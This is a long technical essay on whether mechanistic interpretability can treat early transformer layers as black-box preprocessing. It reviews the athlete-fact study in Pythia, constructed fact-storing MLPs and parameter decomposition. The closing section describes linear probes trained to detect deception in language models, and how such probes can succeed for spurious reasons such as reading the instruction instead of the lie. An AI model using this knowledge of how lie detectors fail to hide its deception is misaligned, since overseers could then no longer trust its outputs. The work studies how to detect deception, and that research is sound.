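# Should interpretability research treat the early layers of transformers as solved preprocessing?

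## What early layers are, and the argument for setting them aside

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and researchers with limited time have to choose which layers to study closely. Some advise concentrating on the middle and late layers, where they expect to find planning and safety-relevant concepts such as deception. On this view, the early layers only turn raw text fragments into usable representations, and researchers don't need to explain how.

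The advice belongs to a wider disagreement about what interpretability is for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can test on current models and connect to concrete safety goals. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defended the older aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because such understanding makes it much easier to find out what is actually going on. Close study of a model's internals also takes computing power and researcher time, makes experiments more complex and slows iteration, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Anyone who takes Nanda's side therefore has an obvious reason to skip computation that looks routine.

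### One sentence through 32 layers

Suppose a model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, is given the text "The capital of Mozambique is". A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces. It might produce seven: "The", "capital", "of", "Moz", "amb", "ique" and "is". The common words stay whole, and the rarer name is split into three.

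The embedding step replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, by looking up that token's row in a table. The lookup ignores the neighbouring tokens, so "ique" gets the same vector in "Mozambique" as in "Martinique" (if the tokenizer splits both names the same way), and nothing in the vector indicates a country in Africa.

From here on, each of the seven positions has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it in two steps, starting with attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Only attention moves information between positions, so the model needs it to combine "Moz" and "amb" with "ique".

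The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the neuron activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix to return to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this step, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. Once attention has put the three fragments in one place, neurons that respond to the combination could add information about the country.

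Neither step overwrites anything. Write x₀ for the embedding at one position, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention and the MLP of layer k add there. Leaving aside layer normalization, a rescaling that the model applies along the way, the vector after the last layer is

x₃₂ = x₀ + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₃₁ + m₃₁).

A final matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. If the model has worked correctly, the first token of "Maputo" is among the most probable.

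Layers 0 to 5 supply 12 of the 64 additions in that sum. This count understates their influence because the model computes each addition from the vectors as they stand at that point. Whatever the first layers add or fail to add at "ique" affects the input to every later layer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defines the early layers as roughly the first 10–20% of the stack. In a 32-layer model, that means about layers 0 to 2 at 10%, or 0 to 5 at 20%. With the 20% cutoff, the middle layers run from 6 to about 20, two thirds of the way up, and the late layers run from 21 to the output.

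That line is a convention, and some researchers instead define early layers by what they do. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) report that some models join word fragments within 1 to 5 layers and others within 5 to 10, depending on how the model encodes token order. Ten layers would be almost a third of a 32-layer model. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which divides a model's work into stages with fuzzy boundaries, treats the first layer as an extension of the embedding. "Early layers" can therefore mean a single layer in one study and ten in another.

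### The researchers' tools

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is an African country". It is usually a direction in activation space, the space of vectors the model computes as it runs. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to matter causally, so strengthening or suppressing it should change the related behaviour. A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out one computation. The circuit for recalling the capital of Mozambique might include early heads that gather the fragments, MLPs that add facts about the country, and a later head that carries the name of the capital to "is".

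Circuits would be easier to trace if each neuron stood for one feature, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models store more features than they have neurons or dimensions, in overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

Researchers try to untangle the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This can be written h ≈ Dz, where D holds the dictionary and z is mostly zeros. The standard training objective penalises both the error in reconstructing h and the total size of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero. In the rules of thumb that Barez and colleagues collect, the dictionary has 2 to 4 times as many entries as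 the vector has dimensions for early layers, and 4 to 8 times as many for middle layers. They also describe the middle layers as the most studied and the richest in features, so the tools have been used more there.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. For example, a probe might test whether the vector at "ique" after layer 5 identifies the continent. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on the model. In an ablation, they remove a component, or replace its output with zero or an average, and observe what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, they might replace the vector at "ique" with the vector at the last token of "Tanzania" from a second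 run. If the model now answers "Dodoma", that vector carried the identity of the country. Researchers usually measure the effect as M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M could be the score of the correct answer.

### Four premises, and what opponents deny

The recommendation to treat early layers as a black box, a part whose inputs and outputs researchers describe without explaining the computation between them, came out of an attempt to work out how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The argument behind it is more general. It has four premises:

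1. Early layers do generic, local preprocessing, of much the same kind whatever the text is about (the preprocessing premise).
2. Researchers can leave the inner workings of these layers closed as long as they understand what comes out (the black-box premise).
3. The computation that matters for safety happens later (the location premise).
4. When something goes wrong early, the error shows up at the later layers that researchers are watching (the visibility premise).

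Early layers are thought of as preprocessing because tokens are a messy input format. A model can do little with "Moz" until it has joined it to the other fragments of the word, so it makes sense for the model to bring in wider context later. Google DeepMind's team proposed a strong version of this idea, hypothesizing that context from more than about ten tokens back enters only after the early layers. Opponents answer that early layers may carry out other computations at the same time. The architecture allows this, since attention in layer 0 can already draw on any earlier position in a long document. A full stop or a common word also needs no assembly, so work on it could begin at once. If some of that work belongs to a particular task, a researcher who skips the early layers misses part of how the model performs the task.

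Supporters of the black-box premise can point to the embedding table. Researchers study what the row for "capital" represents without asking how it came to contain its particular numbers. Supporters can argue that the first few layers should be treated the same way, as a larger table with entries for whole names and phrases. But this table would be too large to inspect entry by entry. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 rows, but it allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens. Most of those are gibberish, and a supporter can fairly restrict the claim to names and phrases that people use. Even so, "understanding what comes out" has to mean generalising from a sample. Opponents therefore raise tokenization faults: strings that the tokenizer splits in an unhelpful way, or vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training. "Fragments go in, words come out" describes ordinary text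 well but does not explain what happens to these inputs.

The location premise motivates the whole argument, and opponents can accept much of it. Even if concepts such as deception do appear most clearly in the middle layers, it doesn't follow that every safety question is about those layers. Barez and colleagues say that researchers most need mechanistic methods for purposes such as finding intents that outputs hide, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. A well-placed probe might be enough to find hidden intents. The other two tasks are harder to confine to a range of layers, since a hidden behaviour may depend on a particular string of tokens, and an account that starts at layer 6 leaves out how the model recognised that string. This is the reason for demanding complete circuits and audits that run from input to output. Such completeness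 is hard to achieve, however. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so early layers that had been set aside would seldom be the only gap in an explanation.

Setting the early layers aside is safe only if the visibility premise holds, meaning that their errors can be seen in later layers. Whether it holds depends on the kind of error. If the early layers fail to join "Moz", "amb" and "ique" at all, the vector that reaches layer 15 would probably look odd, and someone monitoring that layer might notice. If they instead turn the fragments into a clean representation of Martinique, everything at layer 15 looks normal. The later layers reason correctly about the wrong place, and only a comparison with the original text would reveal the mistake. Opponents of the premise have this second kind of error in mind when they say that early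 errors propagate upward. Because the residual stream is additive, the original embeddings remain in the sum and a trace of the true name may survive, but someone would have to think to look for it.

The premises can fail separately. A researcher might concede that early layers do much more than join fragments and still choose not to study them, given a good enough description of their output. Losing the visibility premise would weaken the argument more, because a researcher who studied only the middle layers could not then tell whether the representations there matched the text.

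### What "solved" can mean

"Solved" has at least four senses, so people who disagree about whether the early layers are solved may mean different things by the word.

In the weakest sense of "solved", researchers have described the early layers' function only in terms of inputs and outputs. For example, they can say that these layers turn fragments of a country's name into a representation of the country, and they can support this with probes or sparse autoencoders.

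Researchers achieve something different when they locate the components responsible, for example by showing that the country disappears when they ablate one head in layer 1 and two particular MLPs. This is easy to mistake for an explanation of how those components work. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from the researchers Heimersheim and Nanda that activation patching gives evidence that a component contributes under a specified setup, but not a complete explanation of the algorithm.

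Explaining the weights is much harder. Researchers would have to show how they turn these three fragments into this country, and why other fragments give other countries. Partial successes are still useful. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses the weights alone, without running the model on any text, to derive some aspects of how models join fragments.

Finally, researchers may be able to predict whether the model will misread a new string. This does not require an explanation of the weights, since a list of tokens that were rare in training might already be a fair guide. Even with such an explanation, someone would still have to search an enormous space of inputs to find the ones the model misreads.

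The argument for setting early layers aside does not require anyone to have explained their weights, so the lack of such an explanation is not an objection to it. The black-box premise requires a description of the function these layers compute, covering all the inputs that matter. The visibility premise requires something close to predicting the layers' failures, or at least a reliable way to detect them in later layers. Neither premise requires locating the components, though a researcher who had located them would know which part to examine if a description failed.

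## The athlete-facts study that recommended a black box

The black-box recommendation comes from *Fact Finding*, five Google DeepMind posts in which Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) set out to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They wanted to understand superposition. Most earlier successes in circuit work were on tasks that only a few attention heads carry out, and nobody had a good method for computations spread over thousands of neurons.

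Facts looked like a promising place to find such a computation. A model can always reduce its training error by storing one more fact, so training favors compression. Facts of one type are also easy to compress because the model never has to recall two of them, such as Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport, at the same token. The team guessed that a model like GPT-3 stores more facts than it has neurons.

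The team chose Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, because it was the smallest that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after one worked example about golf, which favoured none of the three sports under study (baseball, basketball and American football). From a larger list, they kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 unfamiliar names, it would be right about 333 times. The threshold was meant to exclude most of these lucky guesses, though it lets some in.

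### From 32 layers to five MLPs

The Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the model's answer. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for an athlete in a different sport, and measured the direct effect on the final scores. Only a few components mattered much. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, which reads the vector at the last token of the athlete's name. The team then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the output weights for the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football". The classifier's accuracy was 98%, compared with 100% for the full model, which the filter guarantees.

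The same classifier also works at layers much earlier than 16. Applied to the vector after layer 6, it picks the right sport about 90% of the time, and by layer 8 it has nearly stopped improving. Accuracy dropped only a little when the team gave the model nothing but the name. The model therefore looks up the sport whenever the name appears, even if the prompt doesn't ask about sport. This is the evidence for what the team calls a multi-token embedding, a representation of the whole name that forms at its last token and carries facts about the person.

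Next, the team replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, which reduced performance only slightly. When they also removed the context, the remaining MLPs reached 94% if the team kept enough of them, and 85% if they kept only those up to layer 6.

That left layers 0 and 1, which combine the parts of the name. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP read the same input in parallel, so MLP 0 receives only one token's embedding and acts as a second embedding table. MLP 1 had little effect on the choice of sport. For names of exactly two tokens, the team could reduce both layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. MLPs 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a representation of the sport. On a filtered set of two-token names, this "effective model" was right 86% of the time.

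This part of the study succeeded. The five MLPs came from a pretrained language model, and the team measured how much accuracy each simplification lost. The effective model gets about one athlete in seven wrong, while the full model gets them all right, but guessing among three sports would score far lower. The circuit spans layers 0 to 6, or seven of 32 (22%), which is slightly past the usual boundary for early layers.

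### Why adding up the two names fails

The five MLPs receive a sum, which is a poor basis for looking people up. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a made-up "Michael Duncan" should not count as a basketball player just because he shares a name with each of them.

Suppose the model computed a basketball score s by adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname. Then

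s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan),

because the same four numbers appear on both sides. If the two real players score 1 each, the two invented ones must also total 2, and at least one of them scores 1 or more. No choice of numbers avoids this. The model has to respond to "Michael" AND "Jordan" together, and it needs the nonlinear step inside the MLPs to do so.

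A single neuron can compute the AND of two names. For example, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, is 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. Pythia uses a smoother function, GELU, which can work in much the same way. But using one neuron per athlete would be very wasteful, and a model that did this would have no superposition to explain. So the question was how the model computes many ANDs with a limited number of neurons.

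### Testing a one-step lookup

The simplest hypothesis the team could think of was single-step detokenization, in which many neurons each compute an AND directly on the raw name tokens. Each neuron responds to many names, and each name activates its own combination of neurons, which together output every fact the model has stored about the person. Google DeepMind describes three experiments that count against this hypothesis.

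If every neuron worked directly from the raw tokens, MLPs 2 to 6 would act in parallel, without needing each other's output. The team tested this with path ablation, replacing what one MLP passes to another with an average while leaving its direct contribution to the later heads alone. Performance dropped significantly, above all on the paths that start at MLP 2, so later MLPs do depend on earlier ones. But the team points out that this dependence could be trivial. MLP 2 might apply some fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later MLPs might simply need that change to work properly. Averaging would then disrupt them even though MLP 2 had computed nothing of interest.

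The second experiment tested whether the same neurons matter for different facts about one person. They should if the neurons compute an AND on "Michael" and "Jordan", because that AND doesn't depend on which fact follows. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete, including his college state, his shirt number, his team and the film *Space Jam*. They ablated every neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time and recorded the effect on each fact. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts. The only pair with a moderate correlation was his draft year (1984) and an Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. Networks sometimes compensate for the loss of a neuron, which could blur such measurements, but a simple one-step lookup leaves little room for compensation.

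The third experiment asked where the AND takes place. The team measured how much more the first name Michael adds to a quantity in the model, such as a neuron's activation, when the surname is Jordan than when it is something else. They called this the non-linear excess. Let a be the average of the quantity for Michael Jordan, b for names like Keith Jordan, c for names like Michael Smith, and d for names with neither part. The excess is then

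(a − b) − (c − d).

A perfect AND gives (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, an OR gives (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1, and anything that just adds up the two names gives 0. The team computed this for the neurons with a strong direct effect on head 20 of layer 16, both before and after the GELU. If those neurons performed the AND, nearly all of the excess would appear at the GELU. In the median neuron, the GELU supplied about 23% of it, so most of the AND had already happened in an earlier layer.

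This last test takes differences of differences of differences, and the team say they made many subjective choices in setting it up and don't want to rely on it too heavily. But it agrees with the path ablation, and the two methods have little in common, so Pythia is very unlikely to be doing a one-step lookup.

### Testing a hash followed by a lookup

The second hypothesis allows for intermediate steps. A hash function turns an input into an output that looks random but is always the same for that input. The team proposed that the first few MLPs do something like this to names. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" would get nearly perpendicular vectors, even though they share a token. Later MLPs would then look up the hashed names, for instance with a neuron whose input weights are the sum of the hashed vectors of all baseball players. Such a neuron could fire for the right people without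 firing for invented mixtures of their names.

Hashing in this strict sense does not depend on meaning. A probe trained to predict an athlete's sport should therefore do no better than chance in the hashing layers, then improve suddenly once lookup begins. The team trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, using ten random splits. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers, with no clean boundary between two stages, although a larger step between layers 4 and 5 suggests some specialisation.

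A strict hash would also treat famous and unknown names alike. To check this, the team paired the first names and surnames in their data and compared the real athletes with the invented combinations. The MLPs produced larger outputs for real athletes as early as MLP 1.

Other evidence is more favourable to the idea. The team returned to the equation about Jordan and Duncan and checked how far each MLP's output departs from it. Most of the MLPs were 60–70% of the way to breaking the additive structure completely. The residual stream, which keeps the original sum, went from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. Randomly initialised layers broke the structure considerably less. A hash would break the structure as the trained layers do, but those layers may be doing other things too.

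The team concluded that the strict version is false, but that a partial version, in which the hashing layers already carry some information about sport, may be true. They also found the partial version extremely hard to refute. In one experiment, they took each athlete's vector and removed every direction it shared with the other 1,500 or so, which eliminates about 60% of the model's 2,560 dimensions. What remained should have been unique to that person. A neuron that detects baseball players still did somewhat better than chance on this remainder, which at first looked like a sign of lookup. But if the other vectors are noisy, removing them doesn't fully remove a shared "plays baseball" direction, so either lookup or that direction could explain the result.

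That neuron is number 6045 in layer 5, and it is the easiest to interpret of anything the team found in the five MLPs. A random baseball player activates it more strongly than a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. It also has a causal role. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. Part of its function is to amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers, but that can't be all it does, because it still separated the athletes at 83% after the team removed the relevant directions from its input weights.

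Even this neuron has no single meaning. In news text it responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket, while on Wikipedia it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". Finding one such neuron among roughly 50,000 shows that parts of the five MLPs can be interpreted, but it falls far short of explaining how they store facts about 1,500 athletes.

### What the team recommended

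Nanda and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months' full-time work. They wrote that "it's fine to just black box these early layers" and treat them as producing multi-token embeddings. They recommended that researchers use tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to study which facts those embeddings contain, and study how later circuits use them, without needing to study how the early layers compute them. The team expected "most of the interesting computation for downstream tasks" to happen in the middle and late layers. They used "downstream tasks" to mean useful questions about a model's behaviour, especially those relevant to alignment.

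This advice is narrower than its later reputation suggests. The team had studied one type of fact in one model. They extrapolated to other cases in which a model recognises a named thing and recalls its attributes, but said that recall with several steps or a richer structure might work differently. They also asked other researchers to challenge the claim, especially by looking for concrete cases where a useful result depends on understanding this kind of tangled computation.

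The team had a good description of what these layers do for athletes' names and had located the computation in five MLPs, but they had no explanation of the weights. Their advice to treat the layers as a black box implies that a good description is enough to call them "solved".

### From "we failed" to "little is lost"

The recommendation depends on two inferences. The first is that, since the study did not find structure, there is probably little to find. The second is that researchers therefore lose little by not looking.

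On its own, the failure is weak support for the first inference. The team tested only two hypotheses from a very large space, and they describe both as specific and rather idiosyncratic to Nanda's intuitions. They had 1,500 facts to constrain about 50,000 neurons. They did most of the work before sparse autoencoders became popular, and said they would probably try using them if they started again, though they didn't expect this to solve the problem. A sparse autoencoder might find a feature for "is Michael Jordan" without showing how the weights get from that feature to basketball.

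They had a better argument, which doesn't depend on their own efforts. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett played baseball. Names carry a few hints (some surnames are famous enough to suggest a sport), but nobody could get most athletes right from a rule. Researchers can hope to find intermediate results inside a network that solves a problem by a general method, but a network that memorises arbitrary pairs may have none beyond the inputs and a gradually improving version of the answer. This would explain why probes for sport improved so smoothly.

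The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found these no easier to interpret, even though they controlled all of the data. Readers can't check those experiments because they are missing from the published posts. Lawrence Chan, another interpretability researcher, noticed the omission, and the team told him privately that they had left the experiments out because the results were all negative.

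The memorisation argument is good, but it applies more to the facts than to how a model stores them. The numbers in a telephone directory follow no rule, yet anyone who knows the entries are alphabetical can find a number and explain why two people called Smith are easy to mix up. Pythia might likewise use a storage scheme that someone could describe in a page, for contents that nobody could compress. The team found that later MLPs depend on intermediate products of earlier ones but couldn't say what those products are, which leaves room for such a scheme.

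The choice of task also limits how widely the conclusion applies. The team deliberately picked facts with no richer structure behind them, which was sensible for a study of superposition but makes the athletes close to the best possible case for the claim that early layers contain nothing to interpret. Failing to find an algorithm there gives little reason to expect the same of early layers that do something other than memorise. Even where the conclusion does apply, the failure is not entirely reassuring, because Nanda and colleagues say that failing at one interpretability task should make people more pessimistic about the next one, wherever in the model it lies.

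For the second inference, the team argued that early layers at an athlete's name are largely insensitive to the preceding text, so the early MLPs can seemingly only insert facts about the person. Anyone who knows which facts they insert then knows what matters about those MLPs. This holds fairly well for names, but in the team's own test with shortened contexts, early layers used some distant text, especially at punctuation and common words.

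It is harder to know whether the list of inserted facts is complete. The team acknowledge in a footnote that this might be hard to verify without understanding the mechanism by which the MLPs add them. Their answer is to substitute the known facts for the MLPs' real output on representative text and measure how much of the model's performance returns. This check is reasonable for ordinary facts but would easily miss rare ones. Suppose the early layers attach some unusual attribute to a name that makes up one token in a million, and that omitting it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.000005, which is too little to notice. But if the attribute triggers some unwanted behaviour, it could matter far more than its effect on the average loss suggests.

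MLP 1 is a mild example from the study. Removing it had little effect on which sport the classifier chose, so the team left it out of the effective model. But they also found signs that it helps later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete at all, and so whether there is a sport to extract. A researcher who had measured only the choice among three sports would have dismissed MLP 1 as unimportant.

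In a comment under the post by Nanda and colleagues, Chan agreed that some memorisation may have no interpretable parts. He gave the example of canary strings, unique sequences that people put in documents to reveal whether a model trained on them. A model that can repeat such a string has learned something with no broader pattern behind it. But Chan hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends heavily on this kind of memorisation. Researchers might then still recognise the circuits that use facts for something dangerous, even if they could not trace how the model builds up those facts or list them all. The athlete study does not test this, because it contains no dangerous capability and no circuit that does more with a fact than report it.

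Nanda later posted a review of the project under the article. He still endorsed the attempt, but called the results "fairly negative" and said they had mostly convinced him that work of this kind is "cursed". He preferred alternatives such as transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP with a larger set of sparse features. He counted the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, but thought the project had taken much too long and that few people had built on it. He valued the negative result mainly because it moved him away from ambitious reverse-engineering, though he noted that other evidence had also done so.

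### Fact stores that researchers built by hand

Since then, a group at Stanford's Hazy Research lab has constructed the weights of an MLP to store a given set of facts, instead of taking a trained MLP apart. If a short procedure can do this efficiently, then a dense, distributed fact store can be intelligible.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact as a pair of vectors, a key such as "France" and a value such as "Paris". An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key matches the correct value better than any other value. Picking one value out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the minimum number of parameters needed to store F facts grows roughly as F log F. Other researchers had found in experiments that trained language models store facts at about this rate, but earlier methods for constructing fact-storing MLPs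 were much less efficient.

In their construction, an encoder maps each key to a short code, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a linear decoder expands the code into the value. This construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the previous one. The study also found that a measure of how tightly the value vectors are packed together very accurately predicted the size of MLP needed for a set of facts. This held both for constructed MLPs and for MLPs trained on the facts by gradient descent. That is some evidence of a regularity in trained fact stores, although these MLPs were trained only to store facts.

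A simpler recipe followed in July 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from a Hebbian memory, a classical model of association. It stores each pair by adding the product of value and key to a matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ.

Given a query q, it returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by the similarity (dot product) between its key and q. Garcia and colleagues put this inside an MLP of the form B((Ax) ⊙ (Gx)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A and G are random matrices. B stores the facts as a sum, as in the formula above, but with each key first passed through A and G. This approximately squares each similarity.

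Squaring happens to solve the Michael Duncan problem. In an idealised case, the four name tokens are perpendicular vectors of length 1, a full name is the sum of its two tokens, and the memory stores "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The weight on "basketball" for each possible name is then:

| Query | Plain similarity | Squared similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
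| Tim Duncan | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A threshold of 3 separates the real players from the invented ones when the memory uses squared similarity, but plain similarity can't separate them. This looks a lot like hash-and-lookup within a single MLP, where the random matrices scramble the name and B does the lookup. Google DeepMind had already said that a randomly initialised MLP should be decent at hashing, and that the knowledge has to go into the lookup.

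The recipe also comes with a theory of its own mistakes. Each stored fact interferes slightly with the others. For evenly spread keys and values, F facts, m neurons and vectors of length d, Garcia and colleagues show that the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. Adding facts shrinks the gap and adding neurons widens it. Keys that crowd together make matters worse. Inside a transformer, attention also delivers a slightly noisy version of the key, so an MLP can hold a fact correctly and the model can still fail to retrieve it if the gap is too small. For the constructed MLPs, this amounts to the most demanding sense of "solved", because the theory indicates which sets of facts will cause trouble before anyone has tested them.

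It is unclear whether any of this describes Pythia. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory after a suitable rescaling, but their theorem takes the MLP's own outputs on a set of examples as the stored values. It therefore holds just as well for an MLP with random weights that has stored nothing, and can't show that a particular layer stores facts. As stated, the theorem also requires at least as many examples as the layer has neurons, while the athlete study had 1,500 names and about 10,000 neurons per layer.

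The best hand-built MLP also needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as one trained by gradient descent to store the same facts, so training evidently finds something that the construction lacks. Pythia spreads its lookup over five MLPs that build on one another, while the constructions use one. To get a one-layer transformer to rely on an inserted MLP, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and hold parts of the attention layer fixed. The residual stream is central to how the early layers of a normal model work together.

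In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues call their approach "constructive, rather than mechanistic" and list the MLPs of pretrained models as an open question. So their constructions show what could be built, but don't explain any trained early layer. They do weaken the "no structure" guess, because they show that a dense set of weights can store arbitrary facts using a scheme that can be written in one line.

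They also suggest how an explanation might be useful. In a one-layer transformer trained on invented facts about books and authors, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts by swapping in a new MLP. This scored 0.999 on a scale that rewards correct edits and penalises side effects, against 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Existing methods have to alter weights whose workings nobody understands. Replying under his team's article, Nanda pointed out that one such method appears to leave the old fact in place and add a new one with a stronger signal. That may not matter to someone who only wants a model to answer differently, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to be sure that the model no longer contains a piece of hazardous knowledge. For that purpose, a description of what the early layers output isn't enough.

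### Taking trained weights apart

Parameter decomposition comes closer to what Nanda and colleagues attempted, because it starts from trained weights. The method splits a network's weights into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Nanda's team doubted that sparse autoencoders could explain how a lookup works, because they split up activations rather than weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version of parameter decomposition that needs less compute, is less sensitive to its settings, and recovers known mechanisms in toy models better than its predecessor did.

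By October 2026, researchers had applied the approach to a small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes how they split the 24 weight matrices of a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Only about 10,000 of them had a measurable effect. The researchers decomposed the first layer in the same way as the others, so the method does not require leaving early weights unexamined.

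It doesn't settle the athlete question. Pythia 2.8B has about 40 times as many parameters, and "early layers" means little in a four-layer model, where the first layer is a quarter of the depth. Even with a list of pieces, researchers would still need to show how particular pieces in MLPs 2 to 6 combine to map "Michael" and "Jordan" together to basketball without doing the same for "Michael Duncan". If the memorisation argument is right, they might find thousands of pieces that each handle an arbitrary handful of names. If Pythia uses something like a Hebbian store, the pieces should show a common pattern in how they scramble names and add up values, and the team's two failed hypotheses would have been early, overly strict guesses at that pattern.

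## Reading deception and other safety-relevant concepts from middle layers

Nanda and colleagues were willing to leave five MLPs unexplained partly because they expected most of the computation relevant to alignment to happen in later layers. Deception is the best-studied test of that expectation. A lie can look exactly like an honest answer, so safety researchers want to detect it from the model's activations, and they have mostly searched the middle layers. Researchers have also found directions in activation space for other safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusing a request.

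### How researchers train a lie detector

The usual detector is a linear probe. Researchers collect honest and deceptive responses and take the residual-stream vector h at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over several. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive response ranks above a random honest one. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

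Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes across the layers of six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from fields such as business ethics and marketing, and used another model to check that each argument supported the intended answer. They then trained each probe to predict whether an argument was for a right or wrong answer, using the vector at the final token.

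Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way up and declined slightly after that. Peak accuracy passed 90% in a model trained for reasoning, reached 70–80% in the larger ordinary models and stayed around chance in the smallest ones. Supporters of the location premise would predict this pattern. But Boxo and colleagues concede that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture true deception.

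The better-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. One of them uses a simpler contrast, in which the model reads an instruction to be honest or dishonest, followed by the same true statement. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using activations on the statement's tokens. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 for this line of work on Llama 3.3 70B. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction that reads layer 22 of the same model's 80 layers, which is only a little above the early ones.

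### Early layers can score well for the wrong reason

Kumar trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models. The models answered 1,000 factual questions, with a system prompt instructing them to answer either honestly or falsely. Probes on even the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.999, whereas Boxo's barely worked on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Kumar also resampled the data to estimate which layer was best. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the median estimate was layer 6 of 34, which is among the early layers, but the 95% interval ran from layer 1 to layer 32, which suggests that almost any layer would have worked.

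The two probes probably had different tasks. In Kumar's data, the honest and deceptive conditions differ only in the system prompt. Attention can move information about that prompt to the last token within a few layers, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the model does with it. Boxo's probe had to separate arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones, which is much harder when the model doesn't know the right answer, as is often the case with small models.

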